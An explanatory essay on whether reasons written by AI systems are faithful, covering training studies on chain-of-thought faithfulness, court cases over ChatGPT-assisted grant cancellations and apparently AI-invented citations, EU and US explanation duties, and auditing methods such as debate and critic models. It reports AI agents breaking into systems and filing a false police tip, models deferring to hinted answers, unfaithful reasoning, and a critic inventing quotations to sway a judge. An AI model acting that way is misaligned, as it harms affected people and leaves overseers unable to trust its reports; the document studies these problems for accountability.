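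The training raised this score by about 35 points. Hase and Potts tested the models on six cues that they had left out of the training. The training also worked better than asking the models for faithful reasoning, even when the instructions described the test. In this experiment, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before the training, but they gained more from it.

When Hase and Potts replaced the cues with more general changes to a question, such as asking for the least likely outcome instead of the most likely, the simulator's accuracy rose by only two points, much less than it had with the cues. The improvement also did not extend to cues against an answer. This could matter for the care-allowance applicant, since an unfamiliar surname may act more like a cue against approving her application than a cue for refusing it.

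Cheah and colleagues used a simpler reward. They inserted a word or an opinion into a question and rewarded the model for mentioning it in the explanation if and only if it had changed the answer. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says Jordan did this to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model may decide that Jordan wanted the credit. A faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy.

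Training raised the scores of two small models from near zero to as high as 0.66, on a scale where zero means that mentions have no relation to influence and one means a perfect match. On sets of questions the models had not trained on, the best score was 0.69. Training on one kind of insertion helped much less with the other kind, and for one model it did not help at all.

In an earlier stage of the same study, the researchers trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became fairly accurate, but their explanations still left out insertions that they could correctly identify as influential. An auditor might therefore learn more by asking directly whether the surname mattered than by asking for reasons, at least with a model trained to answer that question.

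Anwar and colleagues use a method that doesn't require choosing cues. They reward a chain of thought if it makes the model's output more probable than it is on average across the model's attempts at the same question. Suppose a refusal has a probability of 80% after the reasoning the model wrote, but 50% on average across all its attempts. A reader can then learn something about the decision from the reasoning, so it earns a reward. If the refusal is equally likely whatever the reasoning contains, the reward is zero. When applied after the experiment with shortened reasoning, this method recovered 56% of the lost score on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

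No reviewer takes part in that training, so the model isn't rewarded for writing reasons that a particular reviewer likes. But reasoning can predict a decision without explaining it. A chain of thought that focuses on the applicant's cooking and concludes that she should not get the allowance predicts a refusal very well, even if her surname was the deciding factor. However, Anwar and colleagues report that their gains went together with more faithful reasoning, which suggests that predicting a decision and explaining it overlap in practice.

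None of these methods is meant to improve the decision itself. Hase and Potts point out that a model may defer to the professor as much as before and merely admit it. This would still help the applicant. If a refusal letter gives a senior official's note as the reason, she can challenge that reason, and if it gave her surname, the council could hardly defend the refusal.

### Should developers have to keep AI open to scrutiny?

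In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) draw a legal conclusion from the decline in readable reasoning. They argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". They begin with incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke into computer systems without permission or, in one case, submitted a false tip to a real police department.

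The police tip shows why a record of what happened may not be enough. An agent that misread a document needs a different remedy from one that invented an accusation to complete a task, but the tip might look the same in both cases. Legal responsibility often depends on such differences. The court in *Flowers* already knew which jurors the prosecutor had struck and had to decide why he struck them.

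Since *Morgan*, US courts have seldom demanded this much openness from officials. One reason to expect more of a model is that a judge who sees strong evidence of bad faith can order a cabinet secretary to testify, whereas questioning a model only produces more text of uncertain reliability.

The harder objection is that a strict rule against losing scrutability could require developers to hold back general progress. If Wang, Low and colleagues are right, the pretraining that makes models more capable also makes their written reasoning less necessary. Developers could avoid this conflict if some other way of examining models worked as well as reading their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* says OpenAI has no promising substitute yet, though the company is investing in several.

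## How have courts and legislators treated reasons written by AI?

Officials have already based decisions on reasons that a language model wrote. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding projects related to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Before the cancellations, an official asked ChatGPT whether each project on a long list related to DEI, and why. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon held the cancellations unlawful but did not decide whether they were arbitrary.

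### A verdict first, then a reason

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for books, archives, museum displays and teaching. Experts normally review each application, staff make recommendations, and a council advises the chair, who decides. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancelled grants. In the examples he remembered, the recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

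After Trump's orders, NEH's staff rated the grants made since January 2021 as having a high, medium or low connection with DEI and related subjects, or none. In March 2025 two men from DOGE, the "Department of Government Efficiency" that Trump had created to cut spending, took over the review. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh were in their twenties and had never worked in government or administered grants. Fox had already searched the project descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had listed some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants". He then turned to ChatGPT:

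1. He took the short descriptions from NEH's spreadsheet and submitted them one at a time.
2. With each, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no, add a brief explanation and use fewer than 120 characters.
3. He combined the answers with the staff's ratings in a new spreadsheet, which had a column headed "DEI Rationale".
4. He sent the resulting lists to NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales.

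Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no, then justify its answer in about 20 words. Unless Fox was using a version that reasons before it replies, the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. Fox could have asked for the explanation first by changing one sentence of his instructions. The hint experiments suggest that the reasons still might not have been faithful, but they could at least have affected the answer.

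Many of the rationales were accurate but inadequate. ChatGPT answered yes for a project on how plastics companies had persuaded cities to rewrite their building codes, explaining that the industry had influenced municipal officials. This was true but unrelated to diversity. It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture, and for a project to make flap books work on screen, because it would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

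Other rationales would have applied to almost anything NEH funds. ChatGPT linked old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra to DEI on the ground that preserving them shares "valuable cultural heritage". By that reasoning, the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson are also DEI, yet they were among the few projects that DOGE kept. Schauer points out that giving a reason commits a person to treating similar cases alike. A reviewer can easily check for this by comparing the list of grants to keep with the reasons for cancelling the rest.

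ChatGPT's disagreement with NEH's staff was an even simpler warning sign. According to McMahon, Fox used ChatGPT to re-examine grants that the staff had marked as unconnected with DEI. Each time it found a connection, it contradicted people who knew the programme far better than Fox did, but he used these disagreements to find more grants to cancel.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests what Fox and Cavanaugh wanted and had given it to them. This is plausible, since models often follow hints about which answer someone favours, but it was a guess. An expert witness could have tested it by submitting the same descriptions, asking whether each project was unrelated to DEI, and counting how often ChatGPT answered yes to both this and the original question.

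### What the recipients and the court were shown

The people who lost their grants never received ChatGPT's reasons. Fox sent them a standard letter from an address outside NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version gave several grounds, including that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms. DOGE had not checked whether any particular recipient had broken the terms. The letter also said that NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda", but it did not mention DEI or AI.

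The court might not have learned of ChatGPT's part either. When the recipients sued, the government produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. None mentioned AI or explained how the grants had been chosen. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. She relied on the census case, in which internal documents had shown that the stated reason was contrived, and on the principle that the record includes everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, which showed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT.

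Lawyers could now question McDonald about individual rationales. He agreed that several made no sense or showed no connection with DEI, and testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. On 1 April 2025 he had asked Fox to spare projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, while conceding that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

It is less clear how much ChatGPT's answers affected the outcome. McMahon found that 1,057 grants ended only because DOGE associated them with DEI, and Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep. But DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. McDonald described the aim as starting again with "a clean slate". A project may therefore have had little chance of surviving even if ChatGPT answered no, and many of the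 rationales may have justified cancellations that would have happened anyway. The recipients won without anyone having to settle this question.

### What did the judgment decide?

McMahon ruled for the recipients on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment, because the government had withdrawn money from private scholars and institutions over the viewpoint it thought their work expressed. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. They also lacked legal authority, because Congress had given power over NEH's grants to its chair and none to DOGE.

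The recipients also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether ordinary federal trial courts may hear such claims about cancelled grants, which may belong in a specialised court for claims against the government. McMahon resolved neither that doubt nor the claim itself, because the other grounds entitled the recipients to the same relief. The judgment is therefore not a precedent on whether a ChatGPT rationale can satisfy *State Farm*, although McMahon wrote of the "utter lack of reasoning" behind many of the ChatGPT rationales.

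Her ruling on authority also concerned who made the decisions, not their use of software. Fox and Cavanaugh had made decisions that were McDonald's to make, and she described his name on the letters as a "fig leaf". If McDonald had commissioned the same spreadsheet, read it and made up his own mind, the recipients would have had to rely on their other arguments. The case does not establish a ban on agencies consulting a model.

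The government's lawyers suggested that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon's reply, the part of her ruling most likely to matter elsewhere, was that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". Fox had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. He called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the lawyers could name a grant he had saved after disagreeing with a rationale. McMahon compared the argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented cases in a brief, an excuse that judges have shown little patience for.

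This makes the official answerable for the model's reasons whether or not the official has read them closely, but it does not make those reasons faithful. Fox testified that he agreed with the classification of a film about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust because the project amplified "marginalized" female voices. His testimony was better evidence of why he cancelled that grant than anything ChatGPT had written.

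On 7 May 2026, McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The academic societies among the plaintiffs have a separate appeal in the Second Circuit over McMahon's 2025 dismissal of their claims about NEH closing offices and ending programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*.

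### Studies that nobody could find

Three months later, another federal judge did reach the question of arbitrariness, in a case where AI may have written part of an agency's evidence. *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerned grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. Congress reserves three-quarters of the main funding for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, and the rest for testing new ones.

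In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications under new rules. Every programme had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", HHS's term for understanding how a healthy body works, and avoid "normalizing" sex among minors. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education organisation sued.

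The notices cited public health studies in support of body literacy. In a declaration for the plaintiffs, Kate Talmor reported that she could not find five of the seven articles as HHS had cited them. Two appeared to be invented, and the other three resembled articles in different journals. Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that some of the studies seemed not to exist or not to support the claims they were cited for, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

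He did not find that HHS had used AI. He did not need to, because a reference to a nonexistent study is worthless whether AI or an official made it up. This kind of inaccuracy is one of the easiest faults to detect, because a reader needs only a library catalogue to check the reference. By contrast, it took a court order and thousands of documents to discover how DOGE had chosen the humanities grants.

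Nor did the ruling depend on the citations. Cooper found the policy likely to be arbitrary for several reasons that would have applied if all seven articles had been genuine:

- HHS never defined what it meant to "normalize" sexual activity, so applicants could not tell how to comply.
- It acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, yet required the subject in programmes that had to repeat proven methods.
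- It did not address evidence that teaching only abstinence fails to reduce teenage pregnancy.
- It shortened the grants from five years to two without dealing with its earlier view that shorter grants gave recipients too little time.

In the letters cancelling the old grants, HHS told recipients in standard wording that, after reviewing all the course material, it believed some of it normalised adolescent sexual activity. Hennepin County could only guess which lessons HHS objected to. A letter like this may be truthful and still leave the recipient unable to answer it.

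At the hearing, the government's lawyer described a milder version of the policy, in which not every part of a programme had to cover abstinence or body literacy, and teachers could discuss teenage sex if the discussion suited the pupils' age. Cooper thought these qualifications "may be sensible". But they came from a lawyer defending the policy and conflicted with what HHS had published, so under the rule from *Chenery* he could not rely on them to uphold the policy.

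Cooper's conclusions are provisional because he reached them in granting a preliminary injunction, before he had seen the full record. The injunction stops HHS from applying the new policy while the case continues. He declined to restore the cancelled grants for the time being because it was unclear which court may hear such claims, a question that had also troubled McMahon. Georgetown Law's list of filings up to mid-September 2026 did not include a notice of appeal.

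### How much may an agency leave to a model?

Agencies are likely to produce many more such cases. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations, and that the department's top lawyer had told colleagues they needed rules that were "good enough". Using a model's draft is not unlawful in itself. Junior staff and outside contractors have long written drafts for officials to sign, and a court reviews the explanation the agency publishes. It is harder to say whether someone at the agency must have worked through the reasoning themselves.

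Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that automation can undermine the reason for having agencies. Legislators give agencies power, and judges defer to them, largely because they have expertise and can use it flexibly. An agency that relies on a system its own staff cannot explain gives up part of that justification. The humanities case fits this argument closely. NEH had experts, a council and a chair who could see that the rationales were poor, and DOGE overrode them with answers from a tool that Fox did not understand.

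Coglianese and Lehr (2019) are more optimistic, arguing in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that administrative law does not require an agency to reveal everything about how an algorithm works. The agency must adequately justify using the algorithm, which it can do by explaining its purpose and showing through tests that it achieves that purpose. Judges already defer to agencies on technical matters of this kind, as the Supreme Court did in *Baltimore Gas*.

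This approach suits a system that predicts something people can later observe, such as which restaurants will fail a hygiene inspection, because an agency can compare the predictions with the results. It is harder to apply to questions such as whether a museum display "relates to DEI" or a person needs "substantial help", because the answers can only be checked against other people's judgment. Even so, a modest test would have been possible at NEH. Staff could have rated 100 projects without seeing ChatGPT's answers, and Fox could have counted the disagreements before relying on any of those answers. What DOGE did would therefore have failed Coglianese and Lehr's standard, although the standard allows agencies to use a model.

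Slosser's view is that existing duties to explain are enough and that machines should meet the same standard as officials. That standard is also clear to apply in both American cases, since the letters to the humanities scholars would have failed it whoever wrote them, and so would the missing studies. It is less helpful when a model writes a convincing letter. If Fox had asked for 300 words instead of 20 and sent the results to the recipients, many of the rationales would probably have looked much more respectable, and the recipients would have had less reason to suspect how DOGE had chosen them.

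Suppose an agency asks a model to compare two safety rules, and the chain of thought ranks the first higher because it is cheaper, but the published explanation mentions only lives saved. If a court finds the argument about lives unconvincing, the agency cannot fall back on cost under *Chenery*, because it did not give that reason to the public. But challengers might use the chain of thought as evidence that the published reason was a pretext, as challengers used the emails in the census case, though they would first have to obtain it. McMahon's definition of the record would cover working that officials had read, but agencies can often withhold their internal deliberations, and an agency might argue that these include a model's working.

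### Duties written for automated decisions

The duties in these cases apply to public bodies and were not written with software in mind. Legislators have also created duties specifically for automated decisions, and these often apply to private companies. The most developed is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people affected by certain fully automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

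In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, indicated that she might not pay. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data to reach its result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so giving her a complex formula would not be enough.

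The court suggested that the company could provide it by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This counterfactual test gives information that an ordinary statement of reasons does not. If the company told her that she would have passed with the same income and a different address, she would learn that her address had mattered, however sensible the rest of the explanation sounded. But the test shows only the influence of the facts that someone chooses to vary, and the court did not require companies to vary all of them.

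Dun & Bradstreet objected that an explanation would expose its trade secrets. The court ruled that a company with such an objection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot automatically bar disclosure whenever a trade secret is involved.

The right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. But in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, also about credit scores, the same court had already held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend, even if a bank employee makes the final decision. On that approach, an official who almost always adopts a model's answers would struggle to show that he is the one deciding.

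Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more of the decisions that people and machines make together. It applies to high-risk uses of AI, which include marking exams, selecting job applicants and deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article would cover the care-allowance applicant, who could learn that a model had recommended refusal, which the council might not have told her in its letter. But it does not clearly entitle her to know what caused the model to recommend refusal. Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, on which the article's scope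 depends.

American lenders have had a stricter duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The regulation's official commentary requires these to be the actual reasons. A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

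This rule requires the reasons to be faithful, which the general duties in earlier sections mostly do not. It is practical with a traditional scoring system, which adds up points, so a lender can calculate what lowered the total. The commentary allows the lender, for example, to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. If those people average 60 points for credit history and 40 for income, an applicant who gets 20 and 35 is 40 points short on the first and 5 on the second. The lender should tell her that her credit history was the main problem.

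The calculation is less certain when the system does not simply add points. In a more complex model, a short credit history might count against an applicant only if she has also moved recently, and different methods of attributing the decision to individual factors can then produce different principal reasons. A language model that reads the whole application and writes a recommendation may have no list of scored factors. The lender must still give the applicant the actual reasons, and the model's own explanation is weak evidence of what they were.

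Colorado's legislature tried to extend this kind of duty beyond credit. Its 2024 AI law covered decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other important matters. An organisation that used a high-risk system to turn someone down would have had to disclose the principal reasons, including how and how much the system had contributed. It would also have had to let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect and returned to the subject in 2026 with a new bill, SB 26-189.

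Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements for expert testimony to AI judgments that a party offers in court without an expert to explain them. Otherwise, a party might avoid those requirements by submitting the program's output alone. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. A federal rules committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026.

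Under the rule, for example, a party offering Fox's spreadsheet to prove that 1,000 projects promoted DEI would have to defend using short descriptions instead of applications, leaving the term undefined and not testing the results against human ratings. ChatGPT's explanations would not meet that burden, because they came from the system whose reliability was in question.

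## Which parts of legal review could be used on AI judgments?

A county fund gives grants to community projects. An AI system marks each application out of five on the fund's four published criteria, which are local need, a workable plan, value for money and relevant experience. The fund rejects applications that score below 15 out of 20. A village library asks for £20,000 to teach older residents to use online services. The system gives it 4 for need, 2 for its plan, 3 for value and 2 for experience, a total of 11. It then writes a rejection letter explaining that the plan relies on two volunteers and has no timetable.

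An auditor could demand from the fund most of what courts demand from agencies and trial judges, even though she cannot look up the right mark for this plan.

### A record fixed at the time of decision

The auditor would make the fund save the records for the score when the system produces it: the application, the criteria, the instructions to the model, the model's version and all the text the model wrote, including any chain of thought. The auditor could then easily find inaccurate reasons, such as a claim that the library gave no timetable when there is one on page nine of its application. A saved chain of thought may also expose an unfaithful letter, much as the internal emails did in the census case.

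*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that the record of a disputed decision should answer. They include what material the decision-maker considered, which rule applied and how, what the outcome does not establish, and where someone can challenge it. Brandes then wrote two defective records to see which defects could be detected. In one, a system had flagged a change to a medical trial made before the trial began, under a rule that covered only changes made afterwards. In the other, Brandes rewrote a split vote as a unanimous one. Both records passed every automatic check. A careful reader could find the misapplied rule by comparing the dates, but could detect the false vote only by comparing the record with a log not written by the decision-maker.

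Compulsory headings do not guarantee useful answers. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain why they restrict a user's content and file a version of each explanation in a public database. Brandes examined 25 of these statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the box for the facts. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades, but the results support his point that platforms can fill in a required field without answering the question.

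AI adds a way to mislead an auditor with true records. The fund could run the system 20 times on the library's application and save only the run it liked best. The saved record would be genuine, but the auditor would not know about the other 19 runs. Brandes cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing. The auditor therefore needs a log that the fund cannot edit, perhaps from the company that hosts the model.

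### No new reasons later

When the library appeals and points to page nine, the fund might ask the system to explain the score again, and the new explanation might be that the library has never run a course. Under the rule from *Chenery*, the auditor would ignore this and judge the decision by the original letter. The fund could add detail about the volunteers, but it would have to make a new decision to rely on the library's inexperience. The rule prevents the fund from replacing a reason after somebody has shown it to be inadequate or inaccurate.

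It does little to make the original reason faithful. One of Brandes's automatic checks flags a record created more than 24 hours after the decision. That is a sensible limit for a committee, but a model can give a score and write a justification two seconds later, which would pass the check and still be an after-the-fact explanation. The auditor should care more about the order than the delay, and check that the model wrote its assessment of each criterion before it gave the score. The hint experiments showed that even this order does not guarantee faithful reasons.

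### A finding on every criterion

The library's letter discusses only the plan. An auditor who applied the standard for a trial judge's findings would expect a finding on each of the four criteria, with a reference to the part of the application that supports it. The omission matters because even a perfect plan would raise the library's total only to 14, so the library could spend a year recruiting staff, apply again and fail again. The letter also doesn't adequately explain the rejection, since an application with 2 for its plan and full marks elsewhere would score 17 and pass.

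In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested how often language models write letters with this fault. In one case, a family applying for US public housing had too much in savings and also owned a suitable home, either of which made them ineligible. A model correctly explained that their assets exceeded the limit. If the family reapplied with assets under the limit, the housing authority would refuse them again because of the home. Unlike the library's letter, this explanation was adequate and accurate, and it named a rule that had produced the refusal, but it was useless as a guide to what to do next.

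Arunkumar had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. When there were several reasons for refusal, the five most capable commercial models gave the applicant enough information to change the outcome in 92% to 99% of cases, and the smaller freely available models did so in 23% to 70%. Adding one sentence that asked for every applicable rule raised the scores of all 14 models that had been below 90%, with gains of 14 to 61 percentage points. Models still did worse as the number of reasons grew. When at least four independent reasons applied, most of the strongest models and reasoning models gave enough information less than 80% of the time.

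The wording of the reviewer's question made a large difference. Arunkumar had AI judges rate explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave at least 84% of the explanations a 4 or 5. Given one explanation that would help the applicant and one that would not, the best judge rated the helpful one higher only about 62% of the time. When Arunkumar asked the same judge whether acting on the explanation would work, that figure rose to 97%. Another judge reached only 67% on that question, so an auditor should test an AI judge before relying on it.

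For the grant, the auditor would ask whether the library would pass if it fixed everything in the letter. Arunkumar could compute the answer because the rules in those cases were exact, but nobody can compute whether a third volunteer would raise the plan's mark from 2 to 4. A complete set of findings also doesn't show that each finding affected its mark, because a model can write something plausible under four headings as easily as under one.

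### A method that fits the question

A grant system can go wrong in the same way as the damages model in *Comcast*, by using a measure that no longer fits the question. Suppose the fund used to define value for money as cost per participant and now defines it as cost per hour of teaching, but nobody updated the model's instructions. The library's score of 3 for value is then based on the old definition, so the reasons for it are inadequate. The auditor can discover this by comparing the instructions with the published criteria, without knowing anything about running courses.

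Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, automated part of this comparison for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. It works as follows:

1. A language model translates the regulations into logical rules, each linked to the provision it came from.
2. The model translates an official's explanation of a decision into the same form.
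3. A solver, which is a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, compares the explanation, the outcome and the facts of the case with the rules.
4. If they conflict, the solver identifies the provisions involved.

In one case, officials had ended a single person's benefits because her income of $2,678 was above the $2,082 limit, so the solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and left the explanation alone, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule. They did this with 50 real cases and report an overall accuracy of 97.7%. The system was less precise about which provisions were at fault, especially in income cases.

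An explanation that argues for the opposite outcome is about the easiest mistake to detect. Catching an official who counts a kind of income that the rules exclude would be a harder test, and probably a more realistic one. The solver also cannot check whether the stated reason is the real one. The fund could encode its pass mark and maximum grant size, but it could not turn "a workable plan" into a formula without changing what the criterion means, so a reader would still need to assess that part.

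### An answer to the strongest objection

Courts can rely on the losing side to find the weak point in a decision, but the library sees the letter only after the system has done the scoring, and may not have anyone who can argue the case. The auditor could have a second model write the strongest objection to each score, then check whether the assessment addresses it. For example, the objection might be that the two volunteers have taught the same course in the next village for five years. If that is in the application and the assessment does not address it, the reasons given for the low marks on both the plan and experience are inadequate.

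Researchers have tested a similar idea, AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less expert judge. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Their accuracy went from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, in which the AI argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

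*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while judges with a single adviser were right about half the time. The debate result is a real improvement, but it is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. A vote among several judges who had each read the debate reached 62.5%, and discussion among them did not improve on that.

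Replacing the human judge with a model gave mixed results. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues had copies of the same model discuss a case, copies in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it was right. Panels of seven judges that mixed several models did better after discussion. An auditor who wants a second opinion on the library's score should therefore not get it from three copies of the system that produced the score.

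Neither study settles how useful a critic would be to the fund, because the researchers told the systems which side to argue, whereas a grant system gives its own view. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested something closer to the fund's situation. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic improved the judge's performance with three of the five pairs of models tested, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

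In these three pairs, unlike the others, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two pairs, the judge checked much less once a critic joined, and summarised the criticism as if it were testimony. Courts know this failure as accepting a conclusion on the expert's say-so. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the fund could get most of the benefit from a single independent critique. However, five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a program could verify the answers to all these problems.

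The best format for criticism also depends on who reads it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges but did slightly worse with stronger ones.

A critic can also cheat. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies models trained on an AI judge's verdicts, a critic routinely made up quotations instead of checking the mathematics, and it easily swayed the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which the reviewer ignores how persuasive a claim sounds and accepts it only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim gets through. If a false claim has at most a one-in-four chance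 of passing each of three independent checks, it has at most a one-in-64 chance of passing all three. This would work for the claim that the volunteers taught in the next village, which the auditor can confirm with a phone call, but there is no comparable check for whether two volunteers are enough.

### Like treatment of like cases

The auditor could take the reason in the library's letter and search the fund's other decisions for applications that the same reason would have ruled out. If the system gave 4 for planning to a sports club that relied on two volunteers, something other than the number of volunteers probably lowered the library's mark. The Supreme Court made this kind of comparison in *Flowers*, between Carolyn Wright and the white jurors. Comparing cases is the only one of these legal features aimed at unfaithful reasons, and it works without access to the model.

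Comparing decisions has the same weakness here as in court, since no two applications match exactly. The fund can always point to a difference, and a model can supply one in seconds. The comparison becomes convincing only when the same discrepancy appears across many decisions.

Applicants with the same result can also receive very different letters. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested five models on 80 scenarios in hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a name or other sign of the person's background. The scenario stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it. The study reports significant differences on all eight measures, including length and tone. But its tests use the size of each difference and ignore its direction, so ordinary variation in wording could also produce significant differences.

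Veldanda's directional figures are more informative but mixed. On average, Muslim applicants received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christian applicants, and women's explanations were 17 words longer than men's. Length did not differ significantly by race. The result for religion comes from only eight scenarios, so it needs to be replicated. One model occasionally wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. An auditor should look for such gaps even when every letter is adequate and accurate, because an applicant who gets one vague sentence has much less to appeal with.

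### Sending the score back

If the auditor finds the timetable that the letter said was missing, she can remand the score. Remand lets the fund correct inadequate or inaccurate reasons without the auditor having to mark the application herself, though it doesn't detect anything by itself.

How she words the remand will probably affect the result. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues which found that language models rarely correct their own mistakes without reliable feedback. *CompassJudger-2* (2025), which introduces a model built to judge other models' answers, reports a test in which several models revised their work after reading a critique. All of them improved with CompassJudger-2's critiques, but they often got worse with those of a less capable critic. "The timetable is on page nine" is therefore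 a better instruction than "please reconsider", and a mistaken objection from the auditor could spoil a sound score.

Suppose the system corrects the letter but still gives the plan a 2. The missing timetable may never have affected the mark. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models can recover from errors planted in their written reasoning and reach the right answer without mentioning the correction. But the system may instead just have found a better defence of its first answer. Courts face the same uncertainty when an agency reaches the same result after a remand. The auditor can reduce that uncertainty by having the system mark the application again without seeing the first score, since models sometimes adopt an answer because someone tells them they gave it before.

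### What the law assumes about the person deciding

These legal features developed for people, and they rely partly on facts about people that may not hold for a model.

Writing reasons takes a person effort, which can make a judge notice that an argument fails and makes a bad decision harder to defend. The Commerce Secretary's staff took months to find a respectable reason for the census question. A model can produce one with almost no effort. To measure how much the explanations changed with the decision, Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario. The models did so in all but four cases, which failed for technical reasons.

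Text of this kind persuades people. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the AI adviser argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, only 49.3% of the judges still had the right answer. A single rejection letter may be less persuasive, since the advisers had sources to cite and three rounds to make their case, but a convincing letter is still weak evidence that the score behind it is right.

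Because the system can write reasons with little effort, the auditor can also ask it for the best letter awarding the library its grant. If that letter rests on facts in the application and reads as well as the rejection, the stated reasons do not explain why the system chose one outcome over the other. The fund could send such cases to a person. The ease of writing also makes it practical to require findings on all four criteria for 2,000 applications, which few human panels could manage.

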